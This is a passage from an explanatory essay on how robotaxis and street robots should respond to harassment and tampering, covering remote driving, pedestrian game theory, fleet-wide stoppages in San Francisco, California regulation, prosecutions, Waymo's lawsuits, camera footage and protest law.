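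| Let remote staff drive | Depends on staff understanding the scene quickly | A delayed picture could hide a sudden movement | Could clear the lane, with some risk of a low-speed collision |
| Let a rider drive | The rider may be drunk, unlicensed or terrified | High, if the rider panics | High, for the same reasons |
| Let the riders get out | They lose the protection of the car | Little risk from the car, though a fight could start | People on foot in the road |
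| Sound a horn or alarm | May bring help or anger the attacker | Little beyond a fright | May distract other drivers |
| Call the police | No protection until they arrive | Arrest, and any force the police use | Officers can direct traffic around the car |
| Record | No immediate protection | Loss of privacy, shared with passers-by | None |

Waiting is the default and is usually right because most people near a stopped car mean no harm. But during an attack, the attacker decides when the wait ends. The usual engineering term, "minimal risk condition", can obscure this problem because J3016 defines it in terms of reducing the risk of a crash. A stationary car with its hazard lights on can qualify even while somebody is breaking its windows.

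Getting out is rarely better than staying in the car. Fulop thought it was too dangerous to run from a man who was trying to open the doors. Gazetteer SF describes a video of men jumping on and off a Waymo. The bystander who filmed it said the women inside got out and were then locked out, so they lost their shelter without getting away.

Some companies can move a car slowly by remote command, according to the letters that Aurora and its competitors sent to Senator Markey. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff in the United States prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph. It reserves the tool for getting a car off a high-speed road and onto the shoulder, and had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey. Tesla's staff can nudge a car forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors and, as a last resort, drive it themselves at up to 10 mph. Tesla presents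 this as a way to move a car in a compromising position without waiting for help to reach it. That might well include a car under attack, but Tesla doesn't mention attacks in its letter.

Remote driving adds a delay. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its staff in the United States, or 300 milliseconds for a picture to reach them and an instruction to return. In that time a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 27 centimetres at 2 mph, not counting the person's reaction time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 2 mph the delay matters much less, especially if the car's software can still brake.

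Koopman doubts that call-centre workers should have this power, because a passenger would probably need to escape before a stranger could work out what was happening. That argument is more persuasive for an incident like the one that prompted Gazetteer SF's article, in which a man briefly showed a knife outside a stopped Waymo, then shrugged and walked off, than for Fulop's six-minute incident or Watson's ten-minute one, which gave staff time to look through the cameras and ask questions. Koopman thinks a small team of crisis specialists with full control of the car might work better, but says the industry isn't ready to say who would be responsible for their decisions.

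Letting riders take control is the least promising of these ideas. Waymo's software doesn't allow a rider to take over during an incident. If it did, it would have to distinguish a frightened customer from somebody like the man who got into the driver's seat of a Waymo in Los Angeles and tried to steal it. A rider on the way home from a bar may have chosen a robotaxi because they shouldn't drive, and some robotaxis have no steering wheel.

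A horn that the rider can sound seems worth having, since it would have taken very little to let Watson use one. It works best where people within earshot are sympathetic to the rider, but the crowd around Fulop's car was cheering the attacker.

Calling the police is nearly always right but seldom quick enough to end the attack. Staff could at least make the call themselves, as Waymo did without a rider's request in July 2026, when it disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and alerted the police because the two 15-year-olds inside were allegedly drinking alcohol and firing toy guns out of it. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes the case as part of a wider argument over how much these cars record and when companies must hand over the recordings.

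Recording doesn't protect anyone during an attack, though visible cameras may deter some people and the footage may help identify attackers. The company also controls the footage. Barmann reports that Waymo refused to give Watson the recording of the attack on him, saying his request had no proper legal justification. Passengers and bystanders therefore give up some privacy without necessarily being able to use the recordings.

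A company can also keep its other cars away, as Waymo did during the Los Angeles protests. Green suggested that cars avoid parts of San Francisco where many people are in the street. This is sensible for an evening while a crowd disperses, but a permanent rule would deprive whole neighbourhoods of the service because of what a few people there had done.

### Should a car ever move when somebody is close to it?

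Waymo had a strong reason to refuse to move Fulop's car. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and both software and remote staff can be wrong about who is beside the wheels. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because it moved again after stopping.

Fulop could reply that Cruise's software had lost track of the pedestrian, whereas he could see exactly where his attacker was. That difference matters most with one attacker in good light, and much less with several people around the car, because any of them might slip or crouch down.

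A second reason for the rule is that the company doesn't have to judge who is hostile. Somebody beside a stopped robotaxi may be crossing the road, trying to help, or too drunk to notice it. An exception that applied only when passengers reported an attack and staff confirmed it through the cameras would exclude most of the innocent cases. The passengers' word alone can't be enough. A reader commenting on The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* asks whether somebody who had stolen a phone and got into a robotaxi could use the car as a weapon.

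The case against the rule is that it exposes passengers to a risk they did not choose and cannot end. A driver who feared for their life could drive off, and courts could judge whether that was reasonable under the law of self-defence. The Autopian asks whether the same standards could apply to a machine, and argues that society should decide this, not profit-seeking companies. Waymo can answer that the locked car protected all four passengers from serious injury, and that a driver would be another potential victim. The Autopian recounts an 1829 attack in which millworkers wounded the stoker of a steam carriage carrying passengers from London to Bath. Watson's shattered windscreen shows that the car's protection has limits, and ten minutes is a long time for passengers to rely on it.

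Both sides tend to discuss a choice between staying still and driving at a person, but there are other options. Robotaxis pass within a few feet of people all day, so a ban on moving whenever somebody is nearby is stricter than the rule for ordinary driving. An attacker is less predictable than a pedestrian on the pavement, which justifies a wider margin and a very low speed, but doesn't obviously justify staying put when the attacker is at a rear window and the road ahead is empty. A more defensible rule would be never to move towards a person or try to push past one, but to leave slowly through clear space once staff have confirmed an attack. Somebody could still grab the car as it left, so it would have to stop again if it detected contact, and some attacks would continue.

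### The pedestrian's game

A car that always gives way also changes the behaviour of people who have nothing against it. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, analysed this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) using the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both lose badly if neither does.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Waiting has a payoff of −1 for either side. A collision has a payoff of −1,000 for the pedestrian and −100 for a human driver, from guilt and legal trouble. Each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff and then the driver's.

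| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car gives way, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. Which one happens depends on how likely the pedestrian thinks the car is to keep going. If that chance is g, crossing is worth −1,000g on average and waiting is worth −1, so the pedestrian should cross only if g is below one in 1,000.

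A human driver may be drunk, impatient or looking at a phone, so a careful pedestrian often waits. If a robotaxi always gives way, g is close to zero and the pedestrian can cross every time. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to act with impunity around such cars. This could make city neighbourhoods better places to walk, but it would also slow the cars down and could make them less attractive to buy or ride in. Cities might respond with barriers or stricter enforcement against jaywalking.

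The model describes people in a hurry, and people who tamper with cars have different payoffs. Suppose somebody gains 5 from making the car stop, perhaps because friends are watching, and loses nothing by walking away. If g is the chance that the car drives on, standing in the road is worth 5(1 − g) − 1,000g, which stays positive until g reaches about 0.5%. Deterring this person takes about five times the threat that makes an ordinary pedestrian wait. Soni and Fox's proposal that a car should sometimes hold its course works by raising g. To deter a prankster, the car would have to drive on about once in every 200 times, which no company could defend and no regulator should allow.

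So far the prediction has come true only in part. Passengers complain that other road users take advantage of robotaxis, but Waymo completes hundreds of thousands of rides a week on busy streets. One explanation is that the model leaves out courtesy, habit and the law. Another is that most cars still have human drivers, so a pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi may also have to deal with an ordinary car in the next lane. This protection will weaken if robotaxis become a large share of traffic.

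### When many cars stop at once

Stopping is a cautious response for one car, but the cars in a fleet run the same software and may stop all over a city. This has happened twice in San Francisco in recent years without anybody tampering with the cars.

According to the California State Assembly briefing, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times during the power cut that put out the city's traffic lights on 20 December 2025. Those stops add up to at least 53 hours. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and a dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself to demand that the company remove its cars from the streets.

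Waymo said its cars had finished most active trips before returning to depots or pulling over, and it has since updated the software to handle dark traffic lights better. Fortune (2025) quoted Koopman as saying that the cars' software hadn't failed and that this was an "operational management failure". The company is responsible for having enough people to answer and for deciding when to take the cars off the road.

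On 4 July 2026, crowds and heavy traffic were enough to immobilise robotaxis, according to a letter from Lurie to California's transport secretary, quoted by Barmann. Lurie wrote that the cars struggled as the number of vehicles and pedestrians grew, and that by the end of the fireworks they were stuck in traffic lanes, "ultimately bringing traffic to a standstill." Uber also blamed Waymo for much of the gridlock, though it competes with Waymo in the city and has an interest in saying so. It is hard to say how much of the delay Waymo caused, because traffic was already congested and nobody has published a count of stopped cars like the one for December.

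Waymo replied by listing large events its cars had handled well, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl. Lurie wanted the company to share more operational information with local agencies and to prove that its cars could keep people moving before deploying them at such events. He does not seem to have asked for a ban.

These two events affect how a car should respond to suspected tampering. If every alarm made a car wait for a member of staff, an evening with many alarms could leave many cars waiting for the same people, with emergency crews among those stuck behind them. Cars therefore need a safe response that doesn't depend on staff, such as pulling over when the way is clear. The company should also stop sending cars to a district where several are already stuck, and give emergency services a staffed phone line.

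### What standards and regulators require

No standard specifies how a robotaxi should respond when someone attacks it. UL 4600, an American safety standard first published in 2020, addresses the problem most directly. It calls for a company to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The company has to consider misuse and abuse by people as well as faults in the machine. UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for particular behaviours, so a company could propose either a rule that the vehicle never moves near a person or a carefully limited exception to that rule, provided it justified its choice.

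The United Nations rules give less guidance on responding to suspected tampering. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping in cars with a human driver who must take over on request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to stop itself with its hazard lights on. That rule is meant for drivers who have fallen asleep or become ill, and a robotaxi has no driver. The UN forum that wrote Regulation No. 157 later drafted a broader regulation for driverless vehicles, with a target of adopting it in June 2026. The draft also relies on safety cases, along with company audits and monitoring of cars in service. Neither regulation binds robotaxi companies in the United States, which has its own system.

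California's 2026 rules are more specific. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a safety case from any company that wants to deploy driverless cars. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department did not prescribe one standard for the safety case because no single overarching standard for automated driving exists. The department asks each company to set out the standards and methods it used. A company must also describe how it will deal with a car that has reached a minimal risk condition, including who is responsible for what, and how a car would move out of traffic, where practicable, after a failure.

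Article 3.8 also covers contact with passengers. The earlier version required a two-way link between passengers and remote staff in case of "failures" that would endanger people, and the new version adds "other conditions" that would endanger them. Someone trying to break into the car is such a condition, even though nothing in the car has failed. The clause sets no deadline for remote staff to answer.

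Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to maintain a dedicated telephone line for emergency services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). Staff who know the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds, and an officer beside a car must be able to reach them just as quickly through a two-way voice device. A police officer at the scene can also move a car or have the company move it. The 30-second limit directly addresses the 53-minute wait of December 2025.

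The rules require that remote staff be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. They don't require staff to take passengers away from an attacker, and they help someone in Watson's position most once the police arrive.

Article 3.8 nevertheless gives a car some legal room to escape an attacker. Companies must certify that their cars obey traffic law, "except when necessary to enhance the safety of the vehicle's occupants" or other road users. A car could therefore probably cross a solid line or run a red light at an empty junction. The exception covers traffic rules, and reading it as permission to endanger the attacker would be a stretch.

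The state's transport regulator, which licenses the passenger service, has its own requirements, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's new rules leave them unchanged. Since 2020, companies have needed a passenger safety plan that explains how they would respond to hostile people inside or outside the car. A plan to lock the doors and call the police can meet that requirement, so the regulator would have to make a further decision to change the outcome for passengers in the position Fulop and Watson were in.

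### Small robots have more choices

Protecting passengers is the hardest part of the problem, and delivery and security robots carry none. If someone attacks one, the operator can let them damage it and claim on the insurance, because saving a machine worth about $10,000 doesn't justify putting a person at risk.

An alarm is also easier to justify on a robot, since there is no passenger to suffer if it makes the attacker angrier. CNN (2017) reported that when people tried to spray paint on a Knightscope security robot in Los Angeles, it detected the paint, sounded an alarm, and alerted local security and the company's engineers. The people ran away, but the robot's cameras had filmed their licence plate. This account comes from Knightscope, which had an obvious interest in reporting a success. Its robots also work mostly on private sites such as shopping centres and hospitals, where guards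 are close by, while on a public pavement at midnight there may be nobody to alert.

A small robot can leave, too, as the robot in the Osaka mall did when it moved towards taller people. A light robot moving at walking pace is much less dangerous in a collision than a car, so it can move with people close by. It still has to stay out of the road and avoid hitting toddlers. Leaving works better on a bored child than on a determined vandal, because most adults can keep up with the robot.

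A small robot can also create a hazard by stopping. If it shuts down in the middle of a narrow pavement, or lies on its side there, it can force a wheelchair user into the road. A robot that suspects tampering should move to the edge of the pavement if it can, and its operator should send somebody quickly if it can't. Unlike a robotaxi, a robot like Starship's is light enough for a couple of passers-by to lift out of the way.

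## What the law has done

In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors announced that they would ask a court to hold Walker Reed Quinn in custody until his trial over four attacks on Waymos. In November 2026, the Denver District Attorney's Office said it did not believe that the man suspected of trapping and egging about 30 Waymos had committed a crime. Both cities started from laws against damaging property, so most of the difference in how prosecutors responded comes from what happened to the cars.

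### Damage decides the charge

The San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) alleges that Quinn dived on to a Waymo's bonnet and put a cone on its roof sensors on 4 July 2025. It also alleges that he damaged two more cars within half an hour on 29 July, and that on 11 August he stamped on the windscreen of a fourth until it caved in, with a passenger inside. Prosecutors filed three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 of damage, and a fourth for causing less than that after earlier vandalism convictions. SFist's *Guy Seen Climbing Atop Waymo and Vandalizing It Charged* (2025) called all four felonies, but California treats the fourth as a misdemeanour.

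Prosecutors also alleged that Quinn was on release in other felony cases at the time, including one involving damage to a Waymo. Neither they nor the local press seems to have reported a verdict or plea. In July 2026, Barmann still described him only as arrested and charged.

San Francisco prosecutors use the same law for damage to ordinary cars. In 2026 a jury convicted a man of vandalism for smashing a parked car (San Francisco District Attorney's Office, *Man Convicted of Vandalism After Smashing Parked Car with A-Frame*, 2026).

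Matt Jablow, the spokesman for Denver's prosecutors, told the Denver Post that there had been no damage and therefore, in the office's view, no crime. Slashdot reports this as a decision to treat the case as a civil matter. But Jablow also told the news site Denverite that his office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney to find a legal way to stop the man, Tangermann reports. The City Attorney enforces Denver's own ordinances, so the man could still face a lesser local charge.

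Waymo replied that it had lost service time and paid for cleaning. Those losses are damages in the civil sense, meaning that somebody might have to repay them. An egg that washes off may still leave the car undamaged, though the distinction isn't obvious. In *Hardman v Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset* (1986), an English court found that protesters had damaged a pavement with paint that would wash away, because the council had spent money cleaning it. On that reasoning, the Denver man would have damaged every car he hit.

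Even so, the offence would be minor. Colorado grades criminal mischief (vandalism) by the cost of the damage, and the lowest grade covers damage under $300. On the likelier readings of Waymo's figures, cleaning cost at most about $290 a car. Smashing one windscreen is therefore a much more serious offence than trapping several cars, although the trapped cars may well have delayed more people.

### Offences that do not need damage

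Blocking a robot or covering its sensors often causes no damage, but prosecutors can use laws other than criminal mischief. Colorado's offence of second-degree criminal tampering covers meddling with someone else's property to cause inconvenience or annoyance. Another Colorado law forbids throwing any object or substance at a vehicle. On their wording, both seem to fit the Denver case better than criminal mischief does. The office has not publicly explained why it didn't rely on them, and it may only have been answering a question about vandalism.

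California has a similar set. The table gives the main ones in simplified form.

| California offence | What prosecutors must show | Difficulty with robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | Damage, destruction or graffiti | A blocked car usually has none |
| Tampering with a vehicle | Deliberate interference without the owner's consent | May not cover somebody who never touches the car |
| Obstructing free movement | Malicious obstruction of a person in a public place | An empty car is not a person, though drivers stuck behind it are |
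| False imprisonment | Unlawful restriction of somebody's liberty | A rider who can safely get out may not be confined |
| Criminal threats | A serious threat of death or great injury that causes lasting fear | Shouting and banging may not be specific enough |

Most of these offences are misdemeanours, which a busy prosecutor can easily decline to pursue. Enforcement also depends on someone with authority deciding that a stopped car is worth a police visit.

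A passenger's presence changes the legal position more than anything else. A man who stands in front of an occupied robotaxi delays the rider, but under the traditional rule, blocking someone in one direction is not false imprisonment if they can leave in another. The argument for false imprisonment is much stronger when the rider stays inside out of fear of the man. Doug Fulop's attacker could plausibly have faced charges of false imprisonment and making threats.

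Quinn's case suggests that prosecutors may not use these offences even when they could. His fourth alleged attack was on an occupied car, yet all the announced charges concern property. Vandalism is probably easier to prove, since a video and a repair invoice provide most of the evidence and the rider doesn't have to testify. The drawback is that the record then includes the broken windscreen but omits what happened to the rider.

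### New laws mostly regulate the companies

In England and Wales, it is an offence to put something on a road, or to interfere with a vehicle or traffic sign, when any reasonable person would see the danger. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a more serious offence for cases where an automated vehicle then kills or seriously injures somebody. Neither offence requires damage to the vehicle. Somebody who traps a robotaxi on a quiet street without endangering anyone would probably commit neither, but the older offence of wilfully obstructing the highway could apply.

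American lawmakers have concentrated on what companies owe the public when their driverless cars get stuck. California's SB 1246, which the legislature sent to the governor in 2026, would set standards for remote operations and give emergency crews ways to deal with those that obstruct traffic, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* (Office of Senator Dave Cortese). The version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) also covered locally based technicians and manual override systems. Breaking its rules would lead only to civil penalties.

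A federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would standardise how companies deal with emergency services. The bill's announcement, published by San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), lists cases in which driverless cars blocked ambulances and drove into crime scenes.

An Arizona bill of 2022 came closer to regulating interference, but it was aimed at drivers who trick the car into registering them as attentive. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2014* would have prohibited people from overriding an autonomous vehicle's safety features, for example by putting a weight on the steering wheel. None of the three American bills creates an offence for a passer-by who blocks a robotaxi.

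This emphasis is defensible because existing laws already cover most deliberate interference, so a special offence would add little except a heavier penalty. Requiring companies to answer the phone within 30 seconds also helps whether a prankster or a software fault stopped the car.

### Is deceiving a sensor hacking?

A prosecutor might also treat spoofing as an attack on a computer. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), the legal scholar Ryan Calo and a team of lawyers and computer scientists examined this idea under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Three members of the team had worked on the 2017 tests of altered stop signs.

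The Act punishes people who get into a computer without authorisation. It separately punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of a system, even if nothing breaks.

A person might alter a stop sign so that a car's software reads it as a speed limit. It is hard to call this unauthorised access, because the person hasn't entered the car's computer and the camera records whatever is in the street. But the altered sign gives the software information that makes it malfunction, as the person intended. Under a broad reading of the law, this could count as a transmission that impairs the system.

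Calo and colleagues argued that uncertainty about whether the law covers such tricks is itself harmful. If it doesn't, some dangerous conduct may go unpunished and companies may have less reason to protect their systems. If it does, it could apply to researchers who test the systems, or to people who only want to avoid being detected by a machine, for example by wearing make-up that defeats face recognition.

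A later Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), points towards the narrow reading of the access provision. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down for a particular person, and a camera facing a public street has no such gate. The case didn't involve sensors, though, and didn't address the provision on transmissions.

The broad reading of hacking law is hard to limit when people block cars. If a false sign counts as transmitted information, a cone might too, and then it is hard to see why a person standing in the road would be different. All three make the car unavailable to its owner for a while. It would be absurd for a hacking law to apply to somebody standing in a street. The sensible limit is to include false signs but exclude cones, because a car that stops for a cone has read it correctly and its software has not malfunctioned.

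Ordinary traffic law avoids the question of whether an attack counts as hacking. California already forbids people to deface official signs or display unofficial ones that imitate them, whether a human or a machine is reading them. The hacking question matters most for false laser echoes and similar signals, which leave no physical sign and which a human driver would not notice. Those attacks are also the least like what members of the public have been doing.

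### Waymo's lawsuits

A company can sue even when prosecutors won't act. In July 2024 Waymo brought its first two lawsuits against people it accused of attacking its cars, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages*. Waymo accused Ronaile Burton of damaging the tyres of 19 robotaxis over three days in June, and sought about $22,000 in compensation and $66,000 in punitive damages, The Independent reported. It accused Konstantine Nikka-Sher Piterman of deliberately driving his Tesla into the back of a Waymo and then threatening the employee who responded, and sought $45,795 in compensation and $137,000 in punitive damages.

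About three-quarters of the total was therefore meant to punish, which suggests that Waymo wanted other people to hear about the suits. The compensation claimed from Burton was nearly $1,200 per car, well above California's $400 threshold. Suing over a ten-minute blockage would be much less worthwhile, because the lost fares might not cover the filing fee. Neither side seems to have announced how either suit ended.

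Burton also faced criminal charges and pleaded not guilty to 17 counts of vandalism, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office (2024). A judge agreed to keep Burton in custody as a possible risk to public safety. KQED's *Man Charged in 17 Waymo Tire Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis' Cameras* reports that Burton was also accused of slashing the tyres of a rental car, a tow truck and five other vehicles with people in them.

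### Who gets to see the video

Police first arrested and released Burton over three attacks on Waymos. A week later, they arrested Burton again after linking the same suspect to 17 other incidents, all recorded by the cars' cameras. Without the video, police might have had only a few unexplained punctures in different neighbourhoods.

Video doesn't always identify the suspect. In January 2026, a burglar rode to and from a San Francisco yoga studio in a Waymo with 29 cameras (Hughes, *Burglary Suspect Makes A Clean Getaway In A Waymo*, 2026). Police still had no suspect about six months after the break-in (TechSpot, *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car*, 2026). The Denver suspect is also still unnamed, despite the cars' video.

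Waymo refused to give the victim, Sherman Watson, the recording of the May 2026 attack on his robotaxi. Barmann reports that police had classified the attack as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant unless Waymo, as the car's owner, wanted to press charges. "Malicious mischief" is the heading of the part of California's Penal Code that contains felony vandalism, so the label alone doesn't show how serious the police thought the attack was, though Barmann was surprised that they hadn't called it felony vandalism.

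The need for Waymo's cooperation is harder to justify. California prosecutors, not victims, decide whether to bring charges, though in practice they would want the owner to prove the repair cost. Judges there can generally issue warrants for evidence of a felony but only for some lesser crimes. A shattered windscreen would probably cost more than $400, enough for vandalism to be charged as a felony. Watson may also have been a victim of false imprisonment, which doesn't depend on who owns the car.

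Watson could also sue his unknown attackers and subpoena the recording. California's consumer privacy law entitles residents to copies of personal information that large companies hold about them. That might cover pictures of Watson, though Waymo could object that the useful part of the video shows other people.

Waymo contacts the police on its own initiative when riders seem dangerous. In September 2026 it alerted San Francisco police to a firearm in one of its cars, and officers arrested two juveniles with a loaded rifle (*Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle*, 2026). There is a good case for that call, but the company now has a lot of discretion over which incidents reach the police, and it is a party to many of them.

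Critics object on privacy grounds that the cars record everybody who walks past. 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025) reported that police had begun to seek surveillance footage from the cars, which record constantly in order to drive. Los Angeles police had published footage from one in April 2025. Prosecutions that depend on the cameras help victims, but they also support some protesters' claim that the cars are used for surveillance. A rule could reduce this conflict by requiring a warrant for police requests and giving injured or threatened passengers a right to the relevant minutes of video. Neither measure would require companies to keep more video than they do now.

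### Protest and punishment

The US Constitution protects protests against robotaxis but does not give protesters a right to block the street. The Supreme Court said in *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) that demonstrators could not insist on closing a road to people who declined to listen. The UK Supreme Court was somewhat more accommodating in *DPP v Ziegler* (2021), holding that deliberately blocking a road can sometimes be a lawful exercise of protest rights, depending on factors such as how long it lasts and how much disruption it causes.

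Safe Street Rebel's rule of leaving occupied cars alone helped it legally as well as morally, since stopping an empty car isn't false imprisonment. A prosecutor who charged its members would still have had to decide whether a brief protest that damaged nothing deserved more than a fine. The best argument for leniency is that the harm was small and the campaign concerned a public decision. On the other hand, the protests inconvenienced other drivers, and a coned car could delay an ambulance however good the protesters' motives were.

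A longer dispute in Santa Monica, California, led to legal action against both Waymo and residents. Waymo began charging cars at two lots near homes in November 2024, and residents complained of beeping, lights and traffic through the night. Some put cones in the alleys or blocked cars so that others would queue behind them, which locals called "stacking the Waymos", according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Santa Monica orders Waymo to halt overnight operations at charging facilities*. Workers at the lots called the police several times. The police arrested nobody, and Waymo failed to get a temporary restraining order against one resident, The Independent reported in December 2025.

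Meanwhile the city took the residents' complaint to court. On 27 July 2026 a judge barred Waymo from operating the charging lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. The judge found that the city would probably succeed in showing a public nuisance, and that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo, which could charge its cars by day and still run at night, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica*. On 14 August an appeal court suspended the order while it considered Waymo's request for a longer pause, without deciding who was right, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026).

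The blocking may have weakened the residents' case. Waymo's lawyers argued that it had caused much of the noise and congestion, and pointed to a group chat called the "stacking committee". The Samohi, a student newspaper, reported that many of the residents who gave statements had belonged to the chat, but that Waymo's side had reliably shown only one of them to have blocked cars. The judge still granted the order because of evidence about sleep and noise, so the case is weak evidence that blocking works as a tactic.

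No published study shows that prosecuting people reduces tampering with robotaxis or street robots. Quinn was already facing a case over a Waymo when he allegedly carried out his attacks, so if the allegations are true, that case evidently didn't deter him. Burton's alleged attacks on Waymos all happened before the first arrest, and custody followed soon after the second, so that case is no evidence either way about deterrence.

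*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin's review of research on other crimes, concluded that the chance of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Robotaxis film almost everyone who interferes with them, which ought to help, but people have little to fear if they aren't identified and charged. Someone in a rage or a crowd may not think about the cameras.

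Custody can also reduce incidents without deterring anybody, because a person in jail can't stop cars. The effect could be large where one person causes most of the incidents. Waymo's Denver count averages about ten incidents a month, so a month with none after an arrest would be good evidence that the police had the right man. It would be little evidence that the arrest had deterred anyone else. To measure deterrence, researchers would need the company's counts of tampering by other people, per mile driven, before and after the arrest, and similar counts from a city where nobody had been charged.
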